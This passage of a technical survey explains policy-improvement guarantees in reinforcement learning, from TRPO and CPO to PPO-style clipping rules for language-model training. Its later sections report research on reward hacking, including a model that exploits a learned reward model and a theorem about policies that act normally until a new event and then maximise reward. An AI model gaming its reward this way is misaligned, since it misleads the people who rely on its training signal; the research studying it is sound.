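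In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2026) point out that the original guarantees often fail when a network or other approximation replaces a table that has an entry for every situation. They propose two algorithms meant to restore such guarantees for any kind of approximation. One of them also limits how much a single update can lower performance. In initial simulations, both algorithms did better than ordinary policy iteration and its variants.

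## TRPO: limiting how far one update can move behaviour

Kakade and Langford's guarantee covers only mixtures of an old policy and a new one. Schulman and colleagues extended it to any new policy, including one made by adjusting a network's parameters. Their algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update. It works well in many simulated tasks, but the theorem behind it guarantees improvement only for steps far smaller than TRPO takes.

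### From mixtures to any new policy

An adjusted network has no mixture weight, so Schulman and colleagues instead compare the old and new action distributions in every situation and take the largest total variation (TV) distance as α. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$J(\pi')\ge L_\pi(\pi')-\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,\qquad \alpha=\max_s \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

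where L is the surrogate objective and ε is the largest advantage of any action in any situation, ignoring its sign. Returns are not multiplied by 1 − γ here, so with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a return can reach 100.

The corresponding bound for mixtures has a factor of 2 instead of 4, and its ε is smaller because it averages over the proposed policy's actions. The bound that covers every possible policy is therefore looser.

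The proof uses a technique called coupling. If two distributions are a TV distance of α apart, one can draw an action from each so that the two actions match with probability 1 − α. For example, when the router moves from a 50/50 split to 60/40 in favour of plan A, both policies can choose using the same random number between 0 and 1. The old policy picks plan A if the number is below 0.5, and the new policy picks it if the number is below 0.6. They disagree only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time.

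Now run both policies from the same starting point with the same random numbers.

1. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every situation. The new policy's average advantage therefore comes entirely from disagreements, and it is at most 2αε.
2. Until the first disagreement, both runs are in the same situation, so the surrogate makes no error there.
3. The chance of a disagreement before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t. After one, the runs may be in different situations, where the new policy's average advantages can differ by up to 4αε.
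4. Adding up these errors with the usual discount gives at most

$$\frac{4\alpha^2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}.$$

Replacing the second factor in the denominator with the smaller 1 − γ gives the theorem. As with mixtures, the error grows with α² because it requires two disagreements.

Since TV² is never more than the KL divergence, the theorem also holds with the largest KL in any situation:

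$$J(\pi')\ge L_\pi(\pi')-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

An algorithm that picks the policy with the highest right-hand side never lowers expected performance. The right-hand side is a lower bound on a policy's true return, and for the old policy the two are equal. The chosen policy's right-hand side is at least as high as the old policy's, so its true return is at least as high too. The option of keeping the old policy plays the same role in this proof as the ban does in MonoScale's.

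The bound remains a standard starting point. Two 2026 papers on training language models, *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, begin from it.

### The guarantee at practical step sizes

If ε is 1, no single action changes the expected return by more than 1. With γ = 0.99, the penalty factor C is then 39,600. A KL divergence of 0.01, the limit in Schulman and colleagues' experiments, gives a penalty of 396. The return cannot exceed 100, so the theorem does not rule out an update that loses all of it.

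Part of this penalty comes from simplifying the formula. Using Pinsker's inequality halves the penalty to 198. A KL of 0.01 allows a TV of about 0.07, for which the unsimplified formula in step 4 gives a possible error of about 25. This limits the loss but still does not guarantee that the update is an improvement, because a TV of 0.07 can raise the surrogate by at most 2αε/(1 − γ), or 14, which is less than the possible error.

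Even with the unsimplified formula, the possible error is larger than any possible gain once the TV exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, whatever the size of the advantages. For γ = 0.99, that threshold is a change in about 1% of decisions. A KL limit of 0.01 allows seven times as much change.

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a stricter radius of (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is 0.13% for γ = 0.99. When γ = 1, meaning later rewards count in full, the radius is zero and TRPO's theory allows no change.

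Yet *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) points out that TRPO performs best with γ close to 1. The paper's own bounds stay useful at those values because they account for how quickly differences between state distributions fade. In many tasks an unusual action has only a temporary effect. A robot that takes one odd step may be walking normally a second later, but the original proof assumes that it never recovers.

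### The practical algorithm

Following the theorem exactly would make learning extremely slow. TRPO departs from it in several ways, each of which gives up part of the guarantee.

The first change replaces the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence. A smaller penalty would also allow larger steps, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that no single penalty coefficient works well across different tasks, or even throughout one training run. The fixed limit removes the guarantee of monotonic improvement, because TRPO can accept a policy whose predicted gain is much smaller than the possible error in the prediction.

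TRPO also limits the average KL over the situations in the old policy's runs, because a separate limit for every situation would be impractical to enforce. An average limit can allow large changes in rare situations. Schulman and colleagues could limit the maximum KL only on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy. Learning was somewhat slower with that limit than with the average one, but otherwise similar.

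The theorem assumes exact advantages, but TRPO estimates them from a limited number of runs. The single-path version uses complete runs of the old policy. The vine version resets a simulator to selected situations and tries several actions from each. Vine gives more accurate estimates but needs many more simulations and a system that can restart from any situation.

Vine can try all the available actions equally often, as it did on Atari games, so it could also test a newly added agent that never appears in the old policy's own runs.

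Achiam extended the bound to cover estimated advantages by adding a penalty that grows with the largest error in the estimates. To use the extended bound, operators would have to know how large that error is.

The next change makes the calculation feasible for a network with thousands of parameters. TRPO treats the surrogate as a straight line and the KL as a quadratic function of the change in parameters:

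$$\max_{\theta'}\; g^{\mathsf T}(\theta'-\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12(\theta'-\theta)^{\mathsf T}H(\theta'-\theta)\le\delta.$$

Here θ lists the current parameters, θ′ the new ones, and g is the slope of the surrogate. The matrix H describes how strongly each combination of parameter changes affects behaviour. The best direction is s = H⁻¹g, and the longest step within the limit is

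$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s^{\mathsf T}Hs}}.$$

For the 33,500-parameter network that Schulman and colleagues used on Atari, H would have over a billion entries. TRPO avoids building H by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds s approximately from repeated products of H with a vector. Ten rounds of this method on a tenth of the data were enough. Because the line and the quadratic are approximations, the step may exceed the KL limit or lower the surrogate.

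A line search corrects this by calculating the actual surrogate and average KL for the proposed step, then shortening the step until the surrogate improves and the KL is within the limit. Without this check, Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw a catastrophic loss of performance. But the line search uses data from the old policy, so it cannot detect harm in situations that only the new policy reaches.

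Zhao, Li and Wen (2019), in *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization*, add a check on the true return. They run the proposed policy and compute the ratio

$$r=\frac{J(\pi')-J(\pi)}{L_\pi(\pi')-L_\pi(\pi)},$$

which compares the actual gain with the predicted one. If the ratio is too low, they keep the old policy and shrink the trust region. If it is high, they enlarge the region. They also add the standard deviation of the measured return to the predicted gain, to allow for random variation.

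In the earlier search-router example, the surrogate's estimate for the large update was far too high. That update has a ratio of −1.2, so this check would reject it. The small update has a ratio of 0.67. Zhao and colleagues' method combines a trust region with a fallback, but operators have to run the new policy to find out whether it is worse, and they would want to do this in a simulator or on test questions.

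### A bound for the average limit

Achiam also proved what an average KL limit guarantees on its own. If exact advantages are available, a TRPO update satisfies

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ge-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε′ is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any single situation, ignoring its sign. The surrogate cannot fall, because leaving the policy unchanged is always allowed. The only possible loss comes from the change in the state distribution, which the average TV limits, and Pinsker's inequality converts the limit on KL into one on TV.

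This result limits the loss but does not guarantee an improvement. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the loss could be as large as 1,400 times ε′. On a scale from 0 to 100, this limit is informative only if ε′ is below about 0.07. If ε′ were 1, δ would have to be about five billionths to keep the possible loss below 1.

The average limit does not control ε′ either, because ε′ depends on the worst situation. If the new policy behaves very differently in one rare situation, ε′ can be large even though the average KL is tiny.

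### Results on robots and games

The case for TRPO therefore rests on experiments. Schulman and colleagues trained three simulated robots, one to swim, one to hop and one to walk, rewarding forward movement and penalising effort. The policies were networks with 364 to 8,206 parameters. They updated each policy 200 times with δ = 0.01, using 50,000 simulated steps per update for the swimmer and a million for the other two.

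In results averaged over five runs, both versions of TRPO learned to balance a pole, swim, hop and walk. The natural policy gradient moves in the same direction as TRPO but uses a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a fixed KL limit. Even with the best of several step sizes, it learned to balance the pole and swim but not to hop or walk forward. Since the two methods are otherwise so similar, this is good evidence that setting the step size by its effect on behaviour helps.

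The Atari results were more mixed. TRPO learned seven games from screen images in 500 updates, which took about 30 hours per game on a 16-core computer. The single-path version scored higher than DQN on four of the seven games, and the vine version did so on two. UCC-I, a method that learned from a planning program, scored higher than both versions on every game.

| Game | DQN | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
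|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 1,425 | 859 |
| Breakout | 168 | 11 | 34 |
| Enduro | 470 | 535 | 431 |
| Pong | 20.0 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 1,974 | 7,733 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 1,909 | 788 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 568 | 450 |

Schulman and colleagues ran each version only once per game and report that scores vary substantially between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. The results show that one method can learn quite different tasks with the same settings, but they are not evidence that its updates are safe.

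### What accounts for the performance

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined whether the trust region was responsible for these successes. They compared TRPO with PPO, a simpler successor that clips the surrogate objective instead of limiting KL directly. They tested both with and without a set of programming techniques, such as rescaling rewards and clipping extreme observations. The table shows average rewards on three simulated robots, each calculated from at least 80 trained agents.

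| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the techniques | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the techniques | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The techniques raised TRPO's rewards by 9% to 76%, while switching from TRPO to PPO changed rewards by between −22% and +15%. Details that papers often leave out can therefore matter more than the choice between these two algorithms. Some of TRPO's gain may come from its trust region, because the improved version also changed the KL limit during training.

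Engstrom and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between successive policies. TRPO almost always kept the average within its limit, and PPO kept it small too. Because both methods kept steps small, their comparison does not show that large steps would be harmless. They chose TRPO's limits, from 0.04 to 0.13, to maximise reward. These are four to thirteen times the limit in the original experiments, which was already too large for the theorem.

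*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) offers another explanation. TRPO uses a second network to estimate returns, which common software trains for 5 to 80 steps per policy update. The plain policy gradient method, which has no explicit trust region, usually trains this network for only one step. With 50 or more steps, the plain method matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on two more complex ones.

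This is evidence that better estimates can replace an explicit limit, although the experiments compared the plain method with PPO rather than TRPO. It isn't evidence that policies can safely change a lot at once, because in Wang and colleagues' measurements the plain method made one policy step per batch of data and stayed inside PPO's intended trust region. Standard PPO repeatedly left that region.

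Wang and colleagues also point out that TRPO's theory favours very small steps, but the practical algorithm does not follow it. A straight line within a limited region is always highest at the region's edge, so the algorithm tries to take the largest step the limit allows. This makes δ the normal size of an update as well as the maximum.

The amount of data matters too. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, examined updates based on about 2,000 simulated steps, a common amount in later work. The slope estimated from those steps often had little in common with a much more accurate estimate from ten million steps, and sometimes pointed the opposite way. Later in training, changes that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward.

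TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely with several orders of magnitude more data. This may be one reason the original experiments went well, since they used 25 to 500 times as much data per update as is now common. An operator who copies TRPO's KL limit but collects far less data cannot expect the same reliability.

### Small steps and rare situations

A limit that makes each update safe does not keep the system close to its original behaviour, because small changes can add up. The total TV distance from the original behaviour is at most the sum of the distances moved in each update. With a limit of 0.07 per update, it could reach 0.98 after 14 updates, just below the maximum of 1, which would be a complete change of behaviour. From the 15th update on, the limits no longer rule out a complete change.

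Actually reversing a behaviour takes slightly longer. For a choice between two actions, about 20 updates within the limit can take an agent from choosing one 99% of the time to choosing the other 99% of the time. The robots in Schulman and colleagues' experiments were trained for 200 updates. They began with no useful skill, so the accumulated change was the purpose of training.

Operators of a working system may also want to limit the total change. They can do this by measuring distance from a fixed baseline instead of from the latest policy, as language-model developers do with a reference model. However, a fixed limit around the baseline also rules out any improvement that requires a larger change.

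As with MonoScale's audio agent, an average limit lets an update concentrate its whole change in one rare situation. If that situation accounts for 1% of decisions, an average KL of 0.01 allows the probability of an action that the old policy always took there to fall to 37%. If it accounts for one decision in a thousand, that probability can fall to about one in 22,000. For example, a router that rarely deletes files could almost stop asking for confirmation before deleting them.

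If a situation never occurs in the old policy's runs, the average doesn't include it. Behaviour there can still change because the same network parameters control behaviour in other situations.

### Limiting harm as well as distance

A trust region treats all changes of the same size alike, whether they are harmless or dangerous. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, add a direct limit on harm. The operators define a cost, such as 1 for every step a robot spends in an unsafe area, and a maximum d for the expected total. Each update of their algorithm, CPO, solves

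$$\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A^C_\pi(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\quad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta.$$

J_C is the expected total cost, and A^C is the cost advantage, which is how much more an action costs than the policy's average. The averages use situations the old policy reaches and actions the new policy chooses. CPO therefore predicts costs the same way TRPO predicts rewards, and it needs the trust region to keep both predictions reasonably accurate.

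The guarantee has the same weakness as Achiam's bound for TRPO. The true cost can exceed d by up to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage in any situation. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,400 times ε_C, although a robot that was always in the unsafe area would have a total cost of only 100. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would guarantee both monotonic improvement and compliance with the limit, but they expect its steps to be too small for practical use.

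The CPO experiments used simulated robots. In one task, a robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a smaller safe area. In the other, it had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task, with five or ten runs each. TRPO, which ignored the cost, exceeded the limit.

A competing method gradually adjusted a penalty on cost during training. It usually ended within the limit but sometimes exceeded it along the way, for instance when a four-legged robot was learning to run and its costs rose faster than the penalty. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its size. On the same task, a penalty of 1 led to enormous costs, and a penalty of 5 stopped the robot from learning to earn any reward.

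In most of these experiments, Achiam and colleagues gave CPO a safety margin by adding the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe area to the cost, so the robot had to keep some distance from danger. This almost completely compensated for errors in the approximation. Even without it, CPO came close to meeting the limit.

If an update still breaks the cost limit and no nearby policy satisfies it, CPO stops optimising reward and takes steps that only reduce the cost. This is a kind of recovery, but it leads to another new policy rather than back to a known baseline. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) tries to avoid such violations by building the cost limit into the measure of distance, so the shape of the trust region depends on that limit.

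CPO would need changes before it could introduce a new agent, because it measures KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, which rules out giving the new agent any work. TRPO measures it from the old policy to the new one.

Operators also have to define the harm in advance and decide whether limiting its average is enough. An average of one step per run in the unsafe area could mean that every run spends one step there, or that one run in a hundred spends a hundred.

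## PPO and its successors: trust regions in language-model training

TRPO accounts for how every parameter affects behaviour, which takes a lot of computation for a language model with billions of parameters. Its successor, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), replaces that calculation with a simple test on each sampled action, and most reinforcement learning on language models now uses PPO or a variant. The test is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, and several groups proposed better ones in 2026. All of these tests limit change since the latest batch of data. Limiting the total change since training began requires a separate penalty, which many recent recipes leave out.

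### PPO's clipping rule

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token is an action, and the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far. For each sampled token, PPO divides the new probability by the old one to get a ratio r, then maximises

$$\min\big(r\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),\qquad r=\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

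where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability increases the objective until it reaches 0.6, where r is 1.2. Above that the objective is flat, so this token stops contributing to the update. If the advantage is negative, the push to lower the probability stops at 0.4.

Clipping is weaker than TRPO's limit. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates aimed at other tokens can push this token's probability past 0.6, and the clipped objective does not pull it back.

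In principle, clipping has no effect on the first step after new data arrive, because the old and new policies are still identical. It matters because developers reuse each batch for several steps, and the policy changes after the first. They also usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and small numerical differences make the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same network.

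GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) keeps PPO's clipping but estimates advantages using fewer computing resources. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate returns, whereas GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. A prompt that the model always or never answers correctly has no effect on the update.

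### Why a ratio misjudges distance

The total variation (TV) distance between the old and new distributions is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO checks |r − 1| only for the token it sampled. Qi and colleagues give two examples of how misleading this can be.

| | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
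| Common token | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

With ε at 0.2, PPO stops pushing the rare token's probability up once it reaches 0.00012, but it allows the common token's full fall, which moves 19 times as much probability. If the rare token's probability rose by 20% with each batch, it would take about 25 batches to reach 0.01.

To see whether this slows learning, Qi and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and switched off clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned considerably faster. Removing only the upper clipping limit helped little. When only the lower limit was removed, the model improved quickly at first and then got worse.

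They also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. The list includes numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which they consider important for reasoning. But it also includes "the" and the comma. Because the list ranks tokens by raw count, it partly reflects which tokens are common in any text.

### How the guarantee weakens with length

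TRPO's theorem gives no usable bound when later rewards count in full, as they do when a response gets a single reward at the end. Qi and colleagues therefore derived a bound for a response of T tokens:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \text{predicted gain}-2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,\alpha^2,$$

where ξ is the largest possible reward, ignoring its sign, and α is the largest TV distance at any token. The table shows the consequences when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The longest response is the maximum in their largest experiments, and 0.2 is the limit they used there.

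| Tokens | Largest α that keeps the error below 0.1 | Possible error at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0022 | 792 |
| 1,000 | 0.00022 | 79,920 |
| 16,384 | 0.000014 | 21 million |

A possible error of 21 million on a scale from 0 to 1 guarantees nothing. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the possible error, because twice as many tokens can change and each change can affect twice as many later tokens.

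Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces the subtracted term with 4ξ times the expected sum of the TV distances over the response. They recommend it for long responses because it does not grow with T². It helps when an update changes only a few tokens. If the TV distance is 0.02 at one token in a thousand and zero at the rest, this bound limits the error to 0.08, while the T² bound limits it only to about 800. If the distance is the same at every token, the new bound is tighter only when both exceed 8, which is too large to be useful on this scale.

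### DPPO: limiting the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues propose a replacement, DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), which keeps PPO's structure but changes the test for ignoring a sampled token. DPPO ignores the token if the update would push its probability further from the old value and the distance between the old and new distributions already exceeds a limit. Calculating that distance over a full vocabulary of many thousands of tokens would take too much memory, so DPPO usually groups all the tokens except the sampled one together. The TV distance is then the change in the sampled token's probability. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately did no better.

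Under this test the rare token can rise to 0.01, but with a limit of 0.2 the common token can still fall from 0.99 to 0.80. DPPO with this limit never blocks a change that PPO with ε = 0.2 would allow, because the probability moved is |r − 1| times the old probability, which is at most 1. GRPO's upper limit was slightly wider in the large experiments, at 1.27, but this barely affects the comparison. Any advantage of this version over GRPO must therefore come almost entirely from letting rare tokens change more. A second version limits the two-way KL divergence to 0.05 and would block the common token's fall, which has a KL of 0.18.

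A smaller experiment shows that some limit is still necessary. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should eventually get all of them right. DPPO came close to 100%. Two methods with no trust region collapsed, even at a very low learning rate.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a wrong answer, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. The blocked updates made up at most 0.5% of the total.

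The starting point for measuring distance also mattered. Many developers recompute the old probabilities with the training program instead of using those from the program that generated the responses. When Qi and colleagues measured distance from the recomputed probabilities, training collapsed, including in a version of DPPO that was otherwise stable.

The large experiments used Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with higher scores on AIME24 and AIME25 in all five settings, and GRPO collapsed in one of them. In a separate comparison in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, the 8-billion-parameter base model reached 46.7% on AIME24 with DPPO and 34.6% with GRPO. On AIME25 the scores were 32.5% and 20.8%. The gain in coding was much smaller, from an average of 52.4% to 53.8%.

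### Tighter limits on early tokens

DPPO applies the same limit to every token, although an early change can affect far more of the response than a late one. Changing the first token of a 1,000-token solution may lead the model to try a different method, while a change ten tokens from the end can affect little more than the final line. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CPPO, a modified DPPO that tightens the limit on early tokens and keeps a running budget for the whole response.

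It continues to push a token away from its old probability only if

$$w_tD_t\le\min\big(\delta,\ \delta+\delta_b W_{t-1}-S_{t-1}\big).$$

Here D_t is the TV distance at token t, and the weight w_t falls steadily from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last. The limit on D_t therefore rises from δ to 1.25δ. S is the weighted sum of the distances so far, W is the sum of the weights so far, and δ_b is the average distance the budget allows.

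For one model, δ was 0.15 and δ_b was 0.015. Suppose each of the first ten tokens has moved by 0.02, ignoring the small differences in weight. Together they have used 0.20 of the budget, so the eleventh token can move by 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.10 instead of the usual 0.15. If the first ten had moved by only 0.01 each, the eleventh could move by the full 0.15.

With these settings, the worst-case error in Mao and colleagues' bound is an eighth of what it is under a uniform limit of 0.15. For 8,000 tokens, it falls from 2.9 million to 360,000. That is still too large to be a useful guarantee, so the case for CPPO still rests on experiments. The table shows average scores on AIME24, AIME25 and AIME26, in percent.

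| Qwen3 model | GRPO | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 27.9 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| 1.7B-Base | 8.9 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| 8B-Base | 24.0 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| 30B-A3B-Base | 38.2 | 49.2 | 54.8 |

CPPO also beat the four other methods in the comparison on every model. Each score is the method's best during a fixed training period, and Mao and colleagues selected it using the same problems on which they report results. This inflates all the scores, especially for methods whose results fluctuate more.

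Both changes seem to help, since each alone did better than DPPO on the 1.7B model. When Mao and colleagues kept the same set of position-dependent limits but assigned them to tokens at random, the scores fell. This is good evidence that stricter limits at the start help, and that the gain does not come simply from varying the limits.

### One framework for the clipping rules

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* describes each of these algorithms as a choice of distance measure and a choice of how to estimate it from a sampled token. The measure can be TV, KL or another divergence that averages some function of the ratio. PPO estimates that average using only the function's value at the sampled token. The paper proposes an "atomic" estimate, which multiplies that value by the token's old probability, so a large ratio on a rare token adds little to the estimated distance.

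The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics and four coding tests. Before training, the model scored 8.2% and 28.3%.

| Method | Distance | Estimate | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | TV | Sampled token alone | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | KL | Sampled token alone | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO | TV | Sampled token against the rest | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| RIPO | Squared change in ratio | Atomic | 40.5 | 57.2 |
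| New combination | KL | Atomic | 41.5 | 59.7 |

The framework shows how similar the methods are, but the experiment does not fully separate the effect of a better measure from that of a looser limit. All estimates of a given distance used the same numerical limit. The atomic version multiplies by a probability, which cannot increase the estimate, so it allows every change that the sampled-token version allows, and many more.

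Looser limits may have a large effect by themselves. In this comparison, GRPO and DAPO differ only in their upper limit on the ratio, which is 1.2 for GRPO and about 1.25 for DAPO, yet DAPO scored 6.9 points higher in mathematics. Either training is very sensitive to that limit or the scores vary a lot between runs. Testing plain clipping at several widths would help show which explanation is right.

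In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) loosen the limit only where they expect the most benefit. If just one of eight answers to a problem is correct, that answer gets the widest upper limit, and the limit narrows as more answers are correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.0% on AIME24 with this rule and 41.3% with a fixed one. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 73.3% to 76.7%, which is one extra problem out of 30.

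### Distance from the last policy and from a reference model

All these rules measure distance from the policy that wrote the latest batch, so small changes can still add up, as they can under TRPO. Developers usually limit the total by subtracting from the reward a penalty for distance from a reference model, a fixed earlier version of the language model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

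*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises this objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose the reference model gives one response to a prompt 0.1% of the time, and that response earns 1 while all others earn 0. The trained model gives it 13% of the time with β = 0.2, and 96% of the time with β = 0.1. The penalty has the same effect whether the response is a brilliant solution or a trick that fools the grader. Only responses that the reference model never gives are sure to still have zero probability after training.

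The penalty was standard when developers trained models on human preferences. This training uses a reward model, which learns to predict which responses people like but makes mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say the penalty is mainly meant to keep the language model near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's mistakes should be small.

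Many recent recipes for mathematics and coding drop the penalty for moving away from the original model. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* removes it from every method it compares, citing the earlier recipes DAPO and DCPO. The objectives given by Qi and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues also omit it. This is probably because a program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, so there is no reward model for the language model to exploit. A penalty could also hold back the long chains of reasoning that the training is meant to produce, if the original model rarely writes them. Without the penalty, however, these methods set no limit on the total change.

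Tightening a KL limit can block useful changes as well as useless ones. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) took many update steps on one fixed batch of responses to 1,000 prompts. Performance rose quickly and then levelled off, while the model kept drifting. A tighter KL limit lowered the level that performance reached. It worked better to train a model aggressively and then use it to teach the original model, with a limit on how much the original could change. The resulting model performed as well as the aggressively trained model or better, at a much smaller KL, which means that much of the aggressively trained model's drift had brought no benefit.

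### Reward errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

DPPO's limit on each update did not stop a model from exploiting a learned reward in an experiment by Qi and colleagues. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPPO on a reward model's scores and tested it on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of another model. After 150 steps, its length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59.4% to 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO. By step 450, DPPO had raised the average reward from 51 to 70, but the later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues call this reward hacking.

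Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as the true value of a response plus an error. They show that whether a penalty for diverging from the reference model works depends on how often extreme errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Their first theorem states that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

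Suppose, for example, that once in a million attempts the reference model produces a response whose reward is 1,000 too high, and that a new policy does so once in a hundred. The average measured reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.08. If the reward is instead a million too high, and the reference model produces the response once in 10¹² attempts, a new policy can add the same 10 by producing it once in 100,000 attempts, at a KL divergence of only 0.00015. In both cases, the new policy behaves exactly like the reference model in nearly all its responses, so users gain almost nothing.

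This does not work when extreme errors are exponentially rare. If an error of 1,000 had a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, raising that probability to one in a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. They acknowledge that the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

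To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous.

They also searched for sequences that the larger reward model overrated. Using the best one in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only 0.026 according to the paper, or 0.019 when calculated from its figures. These reward models are therefore probably not vulnerable to this extreme failure. Rewards with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer, prevent it altogether, but they don't prevent ordinary reward hacking.

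### What a KL budget lets a model do

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem that also affects bounded rewards. Developers want the trained model to stay close to the behaviour of trusted people, but the reference model only imitates those people. In unfamiliar situations its predictions of what they would do are uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take, and reinforcement learning can select for exactly those actions.

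Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every possible program as an explanation of what it has seen and favours short ones. One explanation is that people behave normally until some new event occurs and then do whatever maximises the reward. Past data cannot exclude this explanation, because the event has not happened yet. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, for instance, the imitator must treat this explanation as at least 2⁻²⁰ times as likely as the ordinary one. A model could then adopt the reward-maximising behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

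Real language models are not such imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a teacher in a conversation with a student. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the model's reward. The reference model was the original Mixtral. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because it either stopped the model from learning or became negligible once the model found a high-reward strategy. The researchers instead built in a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 for each 256-token conversation.

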